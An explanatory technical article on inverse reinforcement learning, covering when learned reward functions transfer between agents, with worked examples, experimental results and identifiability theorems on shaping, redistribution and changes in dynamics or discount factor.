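# Transferring Learned Reward Functions Between Agents: When It Works and When It Fails

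## What does it mean to pass a reward function from one agent to another?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to accumulate a high total over time. A standard argument for IRL is that other agents can use the inferred reward function too. For example, a robot or a car can take a reward function learned from a human expert and find its own way to earn the reward. Whether that works depends on what the two agents have in common.

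### The basic concepts

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) uses the example of a driver who joins a congested freeway from an entry ramp. A state describes the situation at one moment, which in this example means the positions and speeds of the merging car and the cars around it. An action is something the driver can do, such as braking or accelerating gently. The dynamics, or transition law, give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. They cover how the car responds to the pedal and how the other drivers behave, since those drivers are part of the merging driver's surroundings. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the driver taking each action in each state.

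Arora and Doshi sketch a reward function for this driver by hand. An action near the junction earns +1 if it brings the car's speed closer to the speed of the car it must merge behind, and −1 if it widens the difference. This rule covers only speed, but a driver also keeps a safe gap in front and avoids cutting off the car behind, and someone has to decide how many points each is worth. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say they can drive competently but doubt they could write down a reward function for "driving well". IRL offers a way around this problem because people can demonstrate a task even when they can't write down its reward function.

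Braking now affects what happens several seconds later, so an agent needs a way to add up rewards over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The value of a policy π is the total it can expect on this accounting:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

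Here s and a are the states and actions at successive steps, R is the reward function, and E is the average over random outcomes. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the model used in nearly all of this research. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find the policy with the highest value under a given reward, while IRL is used to infer the reward from behaviour.

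Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. The simplest is that the observed agent always acts optimally. Real drivers are less consistent, so much current work instead assumes an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an agent is more likely to take better actions, but every action has some chance of being chosen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this assumption leads to the same choice probabilities as a standard economic model in which people choose the best option but act partly on considerations the observer cannot see.

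### The steps of a transfer

In a transfer, someone first observes the behaviour of one agent, the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"), in a source environment. An algorithm infers a reward function from the observations. A designer then gives that function to a receiving agent in a target environment, which may be the same as the source. The receiving agent looks for a policy of its own that earns as much of the reward as possible, by planning or by trial and error.

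Arora and Doshi describe an early and well-known case in which researchers used an expert operator's recorded flights to learn preferences over 24 features of flying. They then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could perform advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills. Recommendations based on it improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

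The alternative is to copy the policy. Course notes from Stanford University divide imitation learning into learning the expert's policy directly and learning the reward, which imitates the policy only indirectly. Copying is an ordinary prediction problem in which the learner predicts what the demonstrator would do in a given state. It needs no model of the environment and no practice. But small errors compound over time until the copier is in situations quite unlike those in the training data, a problem that *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) calls cascading errors. Abbeel and Ng make the related point that following an expert's recorded path would not work in highway driving, because the traffic is different each time.

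Suppose the demonstrator merged on a dry road and the receiving agent has to merge on a wet one. A copied policy brakes where the demonstrator braked, which is now too late. An agent with the right reward and some knowledge of how cars behave on wet roads can work out that it should brake sooner. The reward specifies the goal but not how to reach it, so the receiving agent also needs a model of its environment, a simulator, or the opportunity to learn from its mistakes.

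### Where the portability claim comes from

Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in 1998. The task is to determine the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, plus its sensory inputs and a model of its environment where these are needed and available. Arora and Doshi also credit him with observing that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy.

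Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They intended the algorithms for teaching machines skilled behaviour and for finding out what natural systems optimise. Their paper also contains the best-known statement of the claim that a task's reward, and not a policy for carrying it out, gives "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

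Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase in 2004 and called it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. Their experiments support "succinct" much better than "transferable". In one experiment, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried reward. Their algorithm had to learn only one weight per block, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the demonstrator's performance than a program that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere. But the learner acted in the same grid, under the same dynamics, as the demonstrator. Their proof guarantees that the resulting policy scores about as well as the demonstrator's on the unknown true reward, but they note that the algorithm may not recover that reward. Lecture slides from McGill University still listed the claim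 as a presupposition in 2024.

Economists make a version of the same argument. Rawat and Rust trace it in part to Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models of people's underlying preferences predict the effects of a new government policy better than summaries of their past behaviour do. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so its records contain little evidence of how people would behave under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to compute what the same people would do under other rates. This corresponds to transferring a reward function to a new environment while keeping the same agents.

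According to Arora and Doshi, a second agent can use the learned reward unchanged if it shares the first agent's environment, actions and goals. If the two agents differ mildly, for example because the second can encounter some additional states, the reward is still a useful basis and probably only needs extending to those states. An earlier version of the survey, Arora and Doshi (2018), lists only environment and goals as things the agents must share. Adding actions corrects that list, because two robots in the same building can have the same job but be able to open different doors.

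They also argue that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable but doesn't make the reward any less transferable. This is persuasive for the demonstrator's true reward, but IRL only estimates that reward. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so we need a separate argument to show that the one an algorithm picked will also transfer.

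### Measuring what a transfer loses

Testing the claim requires a measure of success, and the obvious ones work poorly. Arora and Doshi explain why comparing the learned reward with the true one, value by value, is of little use. Doubling every reward or adding the same constant everywhere leaves the best policy unchanged, so reward functions with very different values can be equivalent in practice. Functions that agree almost everywhere can also produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree has a similar flaw, because a single wrong action when merging can matter more than all the other disagreements.

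It is better to ask how much true reward the receiving agent gives up. Transfer loss is the true reward lost in the target environment by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

transfer loss = V(π*) − V(π̂)

Here π* is the best policy for the true reward in the target environment, and π̂ is the best policy there for the learned reward. Both values are computed in the target environment with the true reward. If the best merging policy would earn 10 and the agent trained on the learned reward earns 7, the loss is 3, no matter how much learned reward the agent collected. The loss is never negative, and it is zero when π̂ is as good as π* under the true reward. Papers often call this loss "suboptimality" or "regret".

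The definition extends what Arora and Doshi call inverse learning error, which makes the same kind of comparison in the demonstrator's own environment. Computing either one requires knowing the true reward, which is easy in a simulation, where the experimenter chose it, but usually impossible with people. The loss is also ambiguous when several policies are optimal under the learned reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour and makes every policy optimal, so the loss depends entirely on which policy the agent picks.

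### An early test with rescue robots

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) is an early study of a reward meant for several agents. It simulated three robots that carry victims out of a building. The Crawler could climb stairs but open doors only by pushing. The Puller could push or pull doors but could not climb stairs. The Walker could do neither.

All three had the same objective, to get the victim out quickly and without further injury. The reward was a weighted sum of penalties for each step walked, each door and each staircase. Doors and staircases were penalized because moving an injured person through narrow or steep places can worsen the injury. The experimenters tried two sets of true weights for steps, doors and staircases. The first was 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, and the second was 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

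The algorithm learned the weights from comparisons instead of demonstrations. It asked a simulated evaluator which of two policies was better, and each answer ruled out some weights. The algorithm kept track of the weights that remained and worked out the best policy for each of the most extreme ones. When no question could narrow the range further, it averaged the remaining extreme weights. The experimenters then gave each robot's learned weights to the other two robots, which found their own best policies. Subtracting each reported score from the best possible score gives the transfer loss.

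| Source of the weights | Receiving robot | Loss, first objective | Loss, second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Puller | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| Walker | Crawler | 0.019 | 0.112 |
| Puller | Walker | 0 | 0 |
| Puller | Crawler | 0 | 0 |
| Crawler | Walker | 0 | 0 |
| Crawler | Puller | 0 | 0.006 |

Seven of the twelve transfers caused no loss of performance, to three decimal places. The worst was from the Walker to the Crawler under the second objective, where the Crawler scored about 16% below its best. The Walker itself performed perfectly with those weights. It could not get through doors, so the door penalty did not affect its behaviour, and the algorithm stopped after three questions with nearly equal weights for all three features. For a robot that can open doors, such weights penalise a door about as much as one step of walking. The true door penalty under the second objective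 was three times as large, so going through a door was never worthwhile. The Puller and the Crawler presumably went through doors they should have avoided.

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that transfer is possible when the robots' skills are similar enough, and they call for a measure of distance between environments to determine how similar the skills must be. Their set-up made transfer easier. The experimenters picked the three features by hand and used the same ones for every robot, so only the weights were unknown, and the evaluator never made a mistake.

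### What can differ between the two agents

The robots differed in their abilities and shared everything else. Other transfers involve other differences, and it helps to keep them apart.

The dynamics can change while the states and actions stay the same, as when the road is wet or the other drivers are more aggressive. The discount factor can change too. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives a collision ten steps away about 90% of the weight of an immediate one, while an agent with γ = 0.9 gives it about 35%. The two may therefore act differently even when their rewards are identical.

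Agents can also differ in their bodies and senses. A truck cannot accelerate like a car, and a vehicle without a rear sensor cannot evaluate a reward that depends on the gap behind it. Whether a difference counts as one of body or dynamics depends partly on how the agents are modelled. Da Silva and colleagues gave all their robots the same three actions and represented a missing skill as an action that leaves the robot where it is, which turns a difference in bodies into a difference in dynamics.

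The task may be new, for instance leaving the freeway instead of joining it. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that performs a sequence of tasks for one person. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person gives it a demonstration. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low, but it can improve only if something about the person's preferences stays the same across tasks.

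Finally, a designer has to decide whose goal the reward expresses. Suppose the designer learns a reward from the driver of the merging car and installs it in a car already on the freeway. The reward is high when the merging car gets in safely, so the second car might make room for the first, or it might apply the reward to itself and try to merge. The demonstrator's goal may also be one that nobody else should adopt. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of several styles. The reward learned from the careful style had a weight of −0.077 on collisions, while the reward learned from a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible had a weight of +0.234.

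## Does a learned reward work when the environment and the goal are the same?

Transfer is easiest when the receiving agent acts in the demonstrator's own environment, with the same actions, discount factor and goal. In theory, the agent can then use the learned reward unchanged if some fairly strict conditions hold. But in practice, new agents trained on a learned reward sometimes do far worse than the agent trained while the reward was being learned, even though nothing else has changed.

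### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a driver always waits for a gap and then merges. A reward of 10 for a safe merge explains this, and so does a reward of 20. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, also explains it, but is useless to a new agent, which would score just as well by driving into the barrier.

According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell responded in 2000 by treating IRL as an optimisation problem and looking for a reward that clearly separates the demonstrated policy from others. This excludes the zero reward but leaves many candidates, and the demonstrations alone don't determine which is the true one.

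### Three changes that do no harm

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Write s′ for the next state, so that R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′)

Potential shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives every state a number Φ(s), the potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

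R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the merging car, Φ might measure progress along the ramp. Adding a constant k to every reward is the special case where Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) in every state.

Next-state redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its average for each state and action:

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, s′) ]

An action's average reward is taken over the next states that the dynamics produce. Suppose an attempt to merge succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure then averages 8, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 40 for failure. Although the second rewards only failure, it gives an agent exactly the same reason to attempt the merge as long as the success rate stays at 80%.

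Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in a given environment in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

It is easy to see why scaling and redistribution are harmless, because one multiplies every policy's value by c and the other leaves every value as it was. Shaping takes a few lines. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds this to its discounted total:

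[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. With γ below 1 and a finite number of states, the last remaining term shrinks to zero, so the sum is −Φ(s₀) no matter what the agent does. Every policy starting from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

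The −Φ(s) term is essential because it makes the agent lose the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again. In Klassen's example, a bicycle gets 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. If a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction to speed up learning, the bicycle gets more reward by riding in circles. This happened in a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20–50 metres.

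Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that doesn't come from a potential can change the best policy. Redistribution depends on such an assumption, because it leaves the best policy unchanged only under the dynamics used to compute the averages.

### What an imperfect demonstrator reveals

A perfectly optimal demonstrator shows only which actions are best. A driver merges whether merging now is slightly or vastly better than waiting. Skalse and Abate show that this information is enough to recover the right set of best policies, but only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action. If the demonstrator always breaks ties the same way, the other actions might have been just as good. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit the demonstrations, because it makes all actions equally good.

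An entropy-regularised demonstrator is more informative, because the frequency of each action shows how good it is. Let α be the weight on the randomness bonus. Then

α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as this agent does, and V(s) is the value of the state itself, with the randomness bonus included. If a driver brakes 60% of the time and accelerates 30% of the time, braking is better by α log 2, or about 0.69α. Under the zero reward the driver would choose all actions equally often, so these frequencies rule it out.

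The value Q(s, a) is the average of the immediate reward plus γV(s′). Substituting this into the equation gives

α log π(a | s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The right-hand side is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V, averaged over next states. The logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is therefore one of the rewards that explain its behaviour, and it differs from the true reward only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy exactly when shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. If the assumed α is wrong, the only further difference between the learned and true rewards is a positive scale factor.

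If an observer knows the demonstrator's full policy and finds any reward that fits it exactly, that reward ranks all policies correctly in the demonstrator's environment, so an agent that optimises it there has zero transfer loss. This result is weaker than it sounds because the logarithm of the policy is one such reward, and it describes only the demonstrator's habits.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

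The observer needs to know the demonstrator's whole policy, including how it would act in states it rarely enters. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) object that this is unrealistic, because in practice there are only finitely many demonstrations. From these, an algorithm can at best find, with high probability, a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Their analysis still assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, which one could arrange by starting some episodes in each state. Recordings of good drivers don't cover states this way, since they contain few examples of how to recover from a skid.

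Some of the observer's assumptions about the demonstrator also have to be right. A wrong α is harmless, but Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

Finally, shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly change how long the receiving agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent trained on a shaped reward makes the same updates as one that trains on the original reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and a bad one slows it down because the agent must first correct its estimates.

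The ideal shaping potential is the value of each state under the best policy. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that with this potential and deterministic dynamics, an agent needs to look only one step ahead, because the immediate reward already accounts for the future. But standard IRL methods don't favor such a potential, because they compare the demonstrator's total reward with the learner's, and shaping cancels out of the comparison.

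### New agents that fail on learned rewards

Researchers often evaluate a learned reward by the performance of the policy they trained alongside it. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee likewise covers the policy their algorithm returns. Neither this kind of evaluation nor the guarantee shows that a new agent could learn the task from the finished reward.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in simulations where they knew the true reward. They learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent they call the sampler produced short clips of behaviour, a simulated judge compared pairs of clips, and a neural network learned a reward from those comparisons. The sampler trained on this reward, then produced new clips, and the cycle repeated. Finally, they froze the reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch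 in the same environment.

One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated runner is rewarded for speed and penalized for effort. The experimenters learned every reward from 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds but varied the sampler's total training, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Training the samplers longer improved their performance but made the new agents perform worse.

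McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips were responsible. With 8 million steps, the clips overwhelmingly showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. A network trained on few clips of the transition from bad to good running may give poor guidance during that transition, which an agent learning from scratch has to make.

Their other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall into two rooms with a doorway two cells wide between them. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Some of the new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The experimenters computed each new agent's policy directly from the learned reward, so poor training can't explain these failures. The samplers had mostly stayed inside, so the network had little data on the outside room and mistakenly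 gave high rewards to some cells there.

Averaging the outputs of five networks solved the problem in this grid. The networks made different mistakes about the outside room, so their average had fewer large errors, and every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance alone would not have revealed the difference between the two rewards.

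These failures don't always occur. In a simpler 10 by 10 grid with a single goal, new agents did slightly better than their samplers, and extra sampler training did no visible damage. All of these tasks are also small, with simple true rewards. Still, McKinney and colleagues reasonably argue that a method whose rewards can't train a new agent has really learned a policy, using a reward along the way, rather than a reward function.

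Sapora and colleagues found the same problem with rewards inferred from demonstrations. In their continuous control tasks, conventional IRL methods consistently produced rewards that failed to train an optimal agent from scratch, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. They attribute this to modern algorithms saving time by improving the policy only a little after each change to the reward. Older methods solve the whole reinforcement learning problem again after every change, which tests each reward by training a policy on it. With the newer methods, the policy becomes good by training on a long sequence of rewards, but a new agent gets only the last one.

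To address this, they average several reward networks, occasionally reset the policy to a random one while learning the reward, and use a more stable training objective. They address slow learning separately, by searching for a potential that makes new agents learn quickly. The search tries random variations and gives more weight to those that work better. The resulting potential worked better than the more obvious choice, the value estimates of an already strong policy. Sapora and colleagues suspect that such estimates are accurate only in states a strong policy visits, while a new agent spends its early training in other states.

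Most of these failures fit the explanation that a new agent starts out acting at random and so enters states the reward was never fitted on. A good fit on familiar states is weak evidence that the reward is accurate on unfamiliar ones. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained to reproduce the true reward on an expert's transitions. In a small grid task, one network's outputs closely matched the true reward, although it had learned a different rule.

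### Rewards with no slope

With maximum-entropy IRL, the objective itself can cause this trouble. The method assumes that the probability of a path τ grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ), and it looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated paths as likely as possible. For each demonstrated path it tries to maximise

log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

where Z is the sum of exp R over all possible paths. It can do so by raising the reward on the demonstrated paths and lowering it everywhere else. Nothing in the objective requires a state near the goal to earn more than a state far from it, unless demonstrations pass through them.

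*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the result in a task where a point moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. The demonstrations were four paths of five steps each. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) learns a reward by training a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Here it produced an X-shaped reward, high along the four paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent that starts between the arms of the X can't tell from the reward which way to go.

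Their alternative, BC-IRL, measures how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrated ones after each policy update. It then traces the mismatch back through the update and adjusts the reward so that the next update will bring the policy closer to the demonstrations. The policy explores while it learns, so the reward has to give useful guidance beyond the demonstrated paths. In the point task, the learned reward increased smoothly toward the goal from every direction.

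The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over three runs. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other maximum-entropy methods, and the exact version computes Z on a grid instead of estimating it.

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New agent, same starting area | New agent, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
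| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning is the clearest retraining failure. Its own policy reached the goal perfectly, but a new agent trained on its reward from the same starting area ended far from it. AIRL, f-IRL and BC-IRL passed that test. AIRL did worse from new starting points, although its figure of 0.53 is very uncertain (three runs, with a standard error of 0.78).

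AIRL's reward peaked roughly at the goal, but the new agent had to find that peak by chance. When Szot and colleagues tripled the training to 15 million steps, the agent got within 0.08 of the goal. More training can fix this kind of optimisation failure, but it wouldn't have helped in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, where the peaks themselves were in the wrong place.

Another experiment used 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm moving its hand to a target. When the targets came from the same region as in the demonstrations, new agents trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded every time, and those trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 96% of the time. When the targets came from a much larger region, success fell to 76% with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with AIRL's. AIRL's original policy scored 38% in the larger region without retraining, so training a new agent on AIRL's reward worked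 no better there than reusing the policy.

### Retraining tests since 2025

*IR³* (2026) reports a recent success with language models. It infers a reward from the outputs of a trained model, the expert, and then trains another policy on that reward. On the true reward, the starting model scored 2.15, the expert 4.55 and the retrained policy 4.41, which closes about 94% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the expert's outputs reached only 3.78, while a method that skips the explicit reward reached 4.52. The starting model was already fairly close to the expert, so the new policy probably encountered fewer unfamiliar situations than a runner that begins with random movements.

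*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) replaces joint training, which alternates between reward and policy, with training each component once, in sequence. On tasks that include a maze and a simulated robot hand, the method recovered rewards at least as well as strong existing methods and in most settings trained two to three times faster. A policy trained this way has to learn from the finished reward because it isn't trained on a long sequence of earlier rewards.

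In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, froze those rewards, and used them to train new agents from scratch. With AIRL's reward, the new agents reached their destinations in 59.1% of episodes. A version that also inferred hidden preferences for each ship did no better, at 59.2%.

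Nobody knows the captains' true reward, so the researchers used arrivals as a proxy, and their other measures didn't all agree with it. AIRL predicted the next move of unfamiliar ships much better than a simpler reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness and wind. However, the complete routes generated with AIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. The simpler reward produced the most realistic routes but did worst at training new agents.

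## Why can a reward that explains behaviour in one environment mislead in another?

Limited data and imperfect training caused most of the failures in the previous section, but a change of environment can cause failure without either. Even if an observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, assumes the right model of how it chooses actions, and finds a reward that fits perfectly, a second agent that optimises this reward in a different environment may still do the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted.

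Some changes to a reward don't affect which behaviour is optimal in the source environment but can affect it in another. Positive scaling is harmless everywhere. But next-state redistribution preserves each action's expected reward only under the dynamics used to compute it, and potential shaping cancels out only for one discount factor. We can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour how much redistribution or shaping a learned reward contains, so the reward can mislead if the dynamics or discount factor changes.

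### A slippery floor

Skalse and Abate use a square grid to show how a change in dynamics can cause this problem. An agent can choose to move up, down, left or right. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the top comes back at the bottom. In the source environment, the floor is slippery, so an agent that chooses "right" moves straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3. The other three actions slip in the same way. In the target environment, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

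Now take two rewards that depend only on the direction in which the agent actually moves.

| Actual move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, the average rewards for each choice are:

- "right": (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under A, and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B
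- "left": (−1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1 under A, and (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1 under B
- "up" or "down": (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 under A, and (0 + 2 − 2)/3 = 0 under B

The two rewards therefore differ only in how they distribute reward, and every policy has the same value under both. An optimal demonstrator goes right in either case. An entropy-regularised demonstrator chooses each action with the same probability under A as under B, so even unlimited demonstrations can't be used to distinguish the two rewards.

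On the exact floor, the agent never moves diagonally. Going right now earns +1 under A and −1 under B, and going left earns the reverse. If A is the true reward and B is the learned one, the receiving agent will walk left forever. With γ = 0.9, it collects −10 in true reward, while the best policy collects +10. The transfer loss is 20, the largest possible in this environment.

The slippery floor fixes only the average of three rewards, one for moving straight right and one for each right diagonal. If moving straight right earns x and each diagonal earns (3 − x)/2, the average is 1 whatever x is. The demonstrations are therefore consistent with any value of x, but on the exact floor x is the only one of the three rewards that matters.

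A reward can mislead even when the two floors differ only slightly. Suppose that in the source environment the agent moves straight 99% of the time and slips onto each diagonal 0.5% of the time. A reward of −1 for moving straight right and +199 for each right diagonal averages 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1, so it also fits a demonstrator who wants to go right. If the leftward rewards are the same with opposite signs, an agent on the exact floor will go left. But such a small difference has this effect only when a rare event carries a huge reward.

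Transferring a reward from the exact floor to the slippery one is no safer. Diagonal moves are impossible on the exact floor, so redistribution can change their reward by any amount. Similarly, someone who drives only where roads never freeze reveals nothing about how much they dislike skidding on ice.

### Why any difference in dynamics is enough

The grid is one case of a general construction. Write T₁(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ in the source environment and T₂(s′ | s, a) for the same probability in the target. Let R₁ be the true reward, and pick any state and action for which the two sets of probabilities differ. Skalse and Abate look for a second reward R₂ that satisfies two equations:

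Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = r

Both sums run over the next states s′. The first equation makes R₂ indistinguishable from the true reward in the source environment. The second gives the action an average reward of r in the target environment, where r can be any number. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

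The demonstrations therefore place no limit on how good or bad the action looks in the target environment. The choice of r can make a bad action look best or the best action look bad, even if the dynamics differ for only one state and action.

### A more patient agent

Shaping causes the corresponding problem when the discount factor changes. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent starts in state s₀ and has to reach the final state s₂, either directly or through s₁.

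Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by shaping with discount factor γ₁. The potential is X in s₁ and zero in the other two states. This adds γ₁X to the reward for the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts X from the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂. The demonstrator discounts the second step by γ₁, so the two changes cancel. For an agent with discount factor γ₂ they leave

γ₁X − γ₂X = (γ₁ − γ₂)X

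With γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.95 and X = 100, the detour gains 90 immediately and loses 100 one step later. The patient agent discounts that loss to 95, so the detour looks 5 worse than it is.

That can easily change the decision. Suppose that under the true reward, the direct step earns 1, while the detour earns 0 on its first step and 3 on its second. The detour is worth 2.7 to the demonstrator and 2.85 to the patient agent, so both should take it. The shaped reward gives 90 for the first step and −97 for the second. The demonstrator still values the detour at 90 − 0.9 × 97 = 2.7, but the patient agent values it at 90 − 0.95 × 97 = −2.15, so it goes straight to s₂ and earns 1 instead of 2.85, a transfer loss of 1.85.

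The same thing happens on longer paths. The shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) can be split into γ₂Φ(s′) and (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). The first part cancels along the path as usual, but the second remains as an extra reward every time the agent enters a state. An agent that is more patient than the demonstrator gets a penalty for entering states with a high potential, and a less patient agent gets a bonus. If the potential measures a merging car's progress along the ramp, the more patient agent loses reward for making progress. A designer who adds a potential to help new agents learn faster should therefore recompute the shaping whenever the discount factor changes.

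### What the theorems say

Skalse and Abate prove that these problems affect nearly all current IRL. Their results concern a behavioural model, f, which turns a reward into behaviour given the dynamics and the discount factor. Most IRL research assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value under the best policy. In all three models, redistributing the reward with the demonstrator's own dynamics or shaping it with the demonstrator's own discount factor leaves the behaviour unchanged.

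Theorem 52 covers a change of dynamics. It assumes that redistribution with T₁ doesn't affect the behaviour, and that T₂ differs from T₁ for at least one action in one state. Then there are two rewards for which

f(R₁) = f(R₂) under T₁, but Opt(R₁) ≠ Opt(R₂) under T₂

where Opt(R) is the set of best policies for reward R. The observer can't tell the two rewards apart, but they call for different behaviour in the target environment.

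Theorem 54 covers a change of discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂. It assumes that shaping with γ₁ doesn't affect the behaviour, and that in at least one state the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. Then there are two rewards for which

f(R₁) = f(R₂) under γ₁, but Opt(R₁) ≠ Opt(R₂) under γ₂

The condition on actions is very mild, because without it no choice would affect the future and the discount factor would be irrelevant. The proof compares the zero reward with a reward that consists only of shaping. Both rewards make all policies equally good for the demonstrator, but the shaping makes some policies better than others for an agent with a different discount factor.

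Both theorems assume that the number of states and actions is finite and that every state is reachable. They also assume that the observer sees the entire policy, so more demonstrations in the same environment can't solve the problem.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

These two theorems show that the best policies can differ, but the difference might be trivial. Measuring it requires a distance between rewards. Comparing rewards value by value doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are also close together, although they rank all policies in opposite order.

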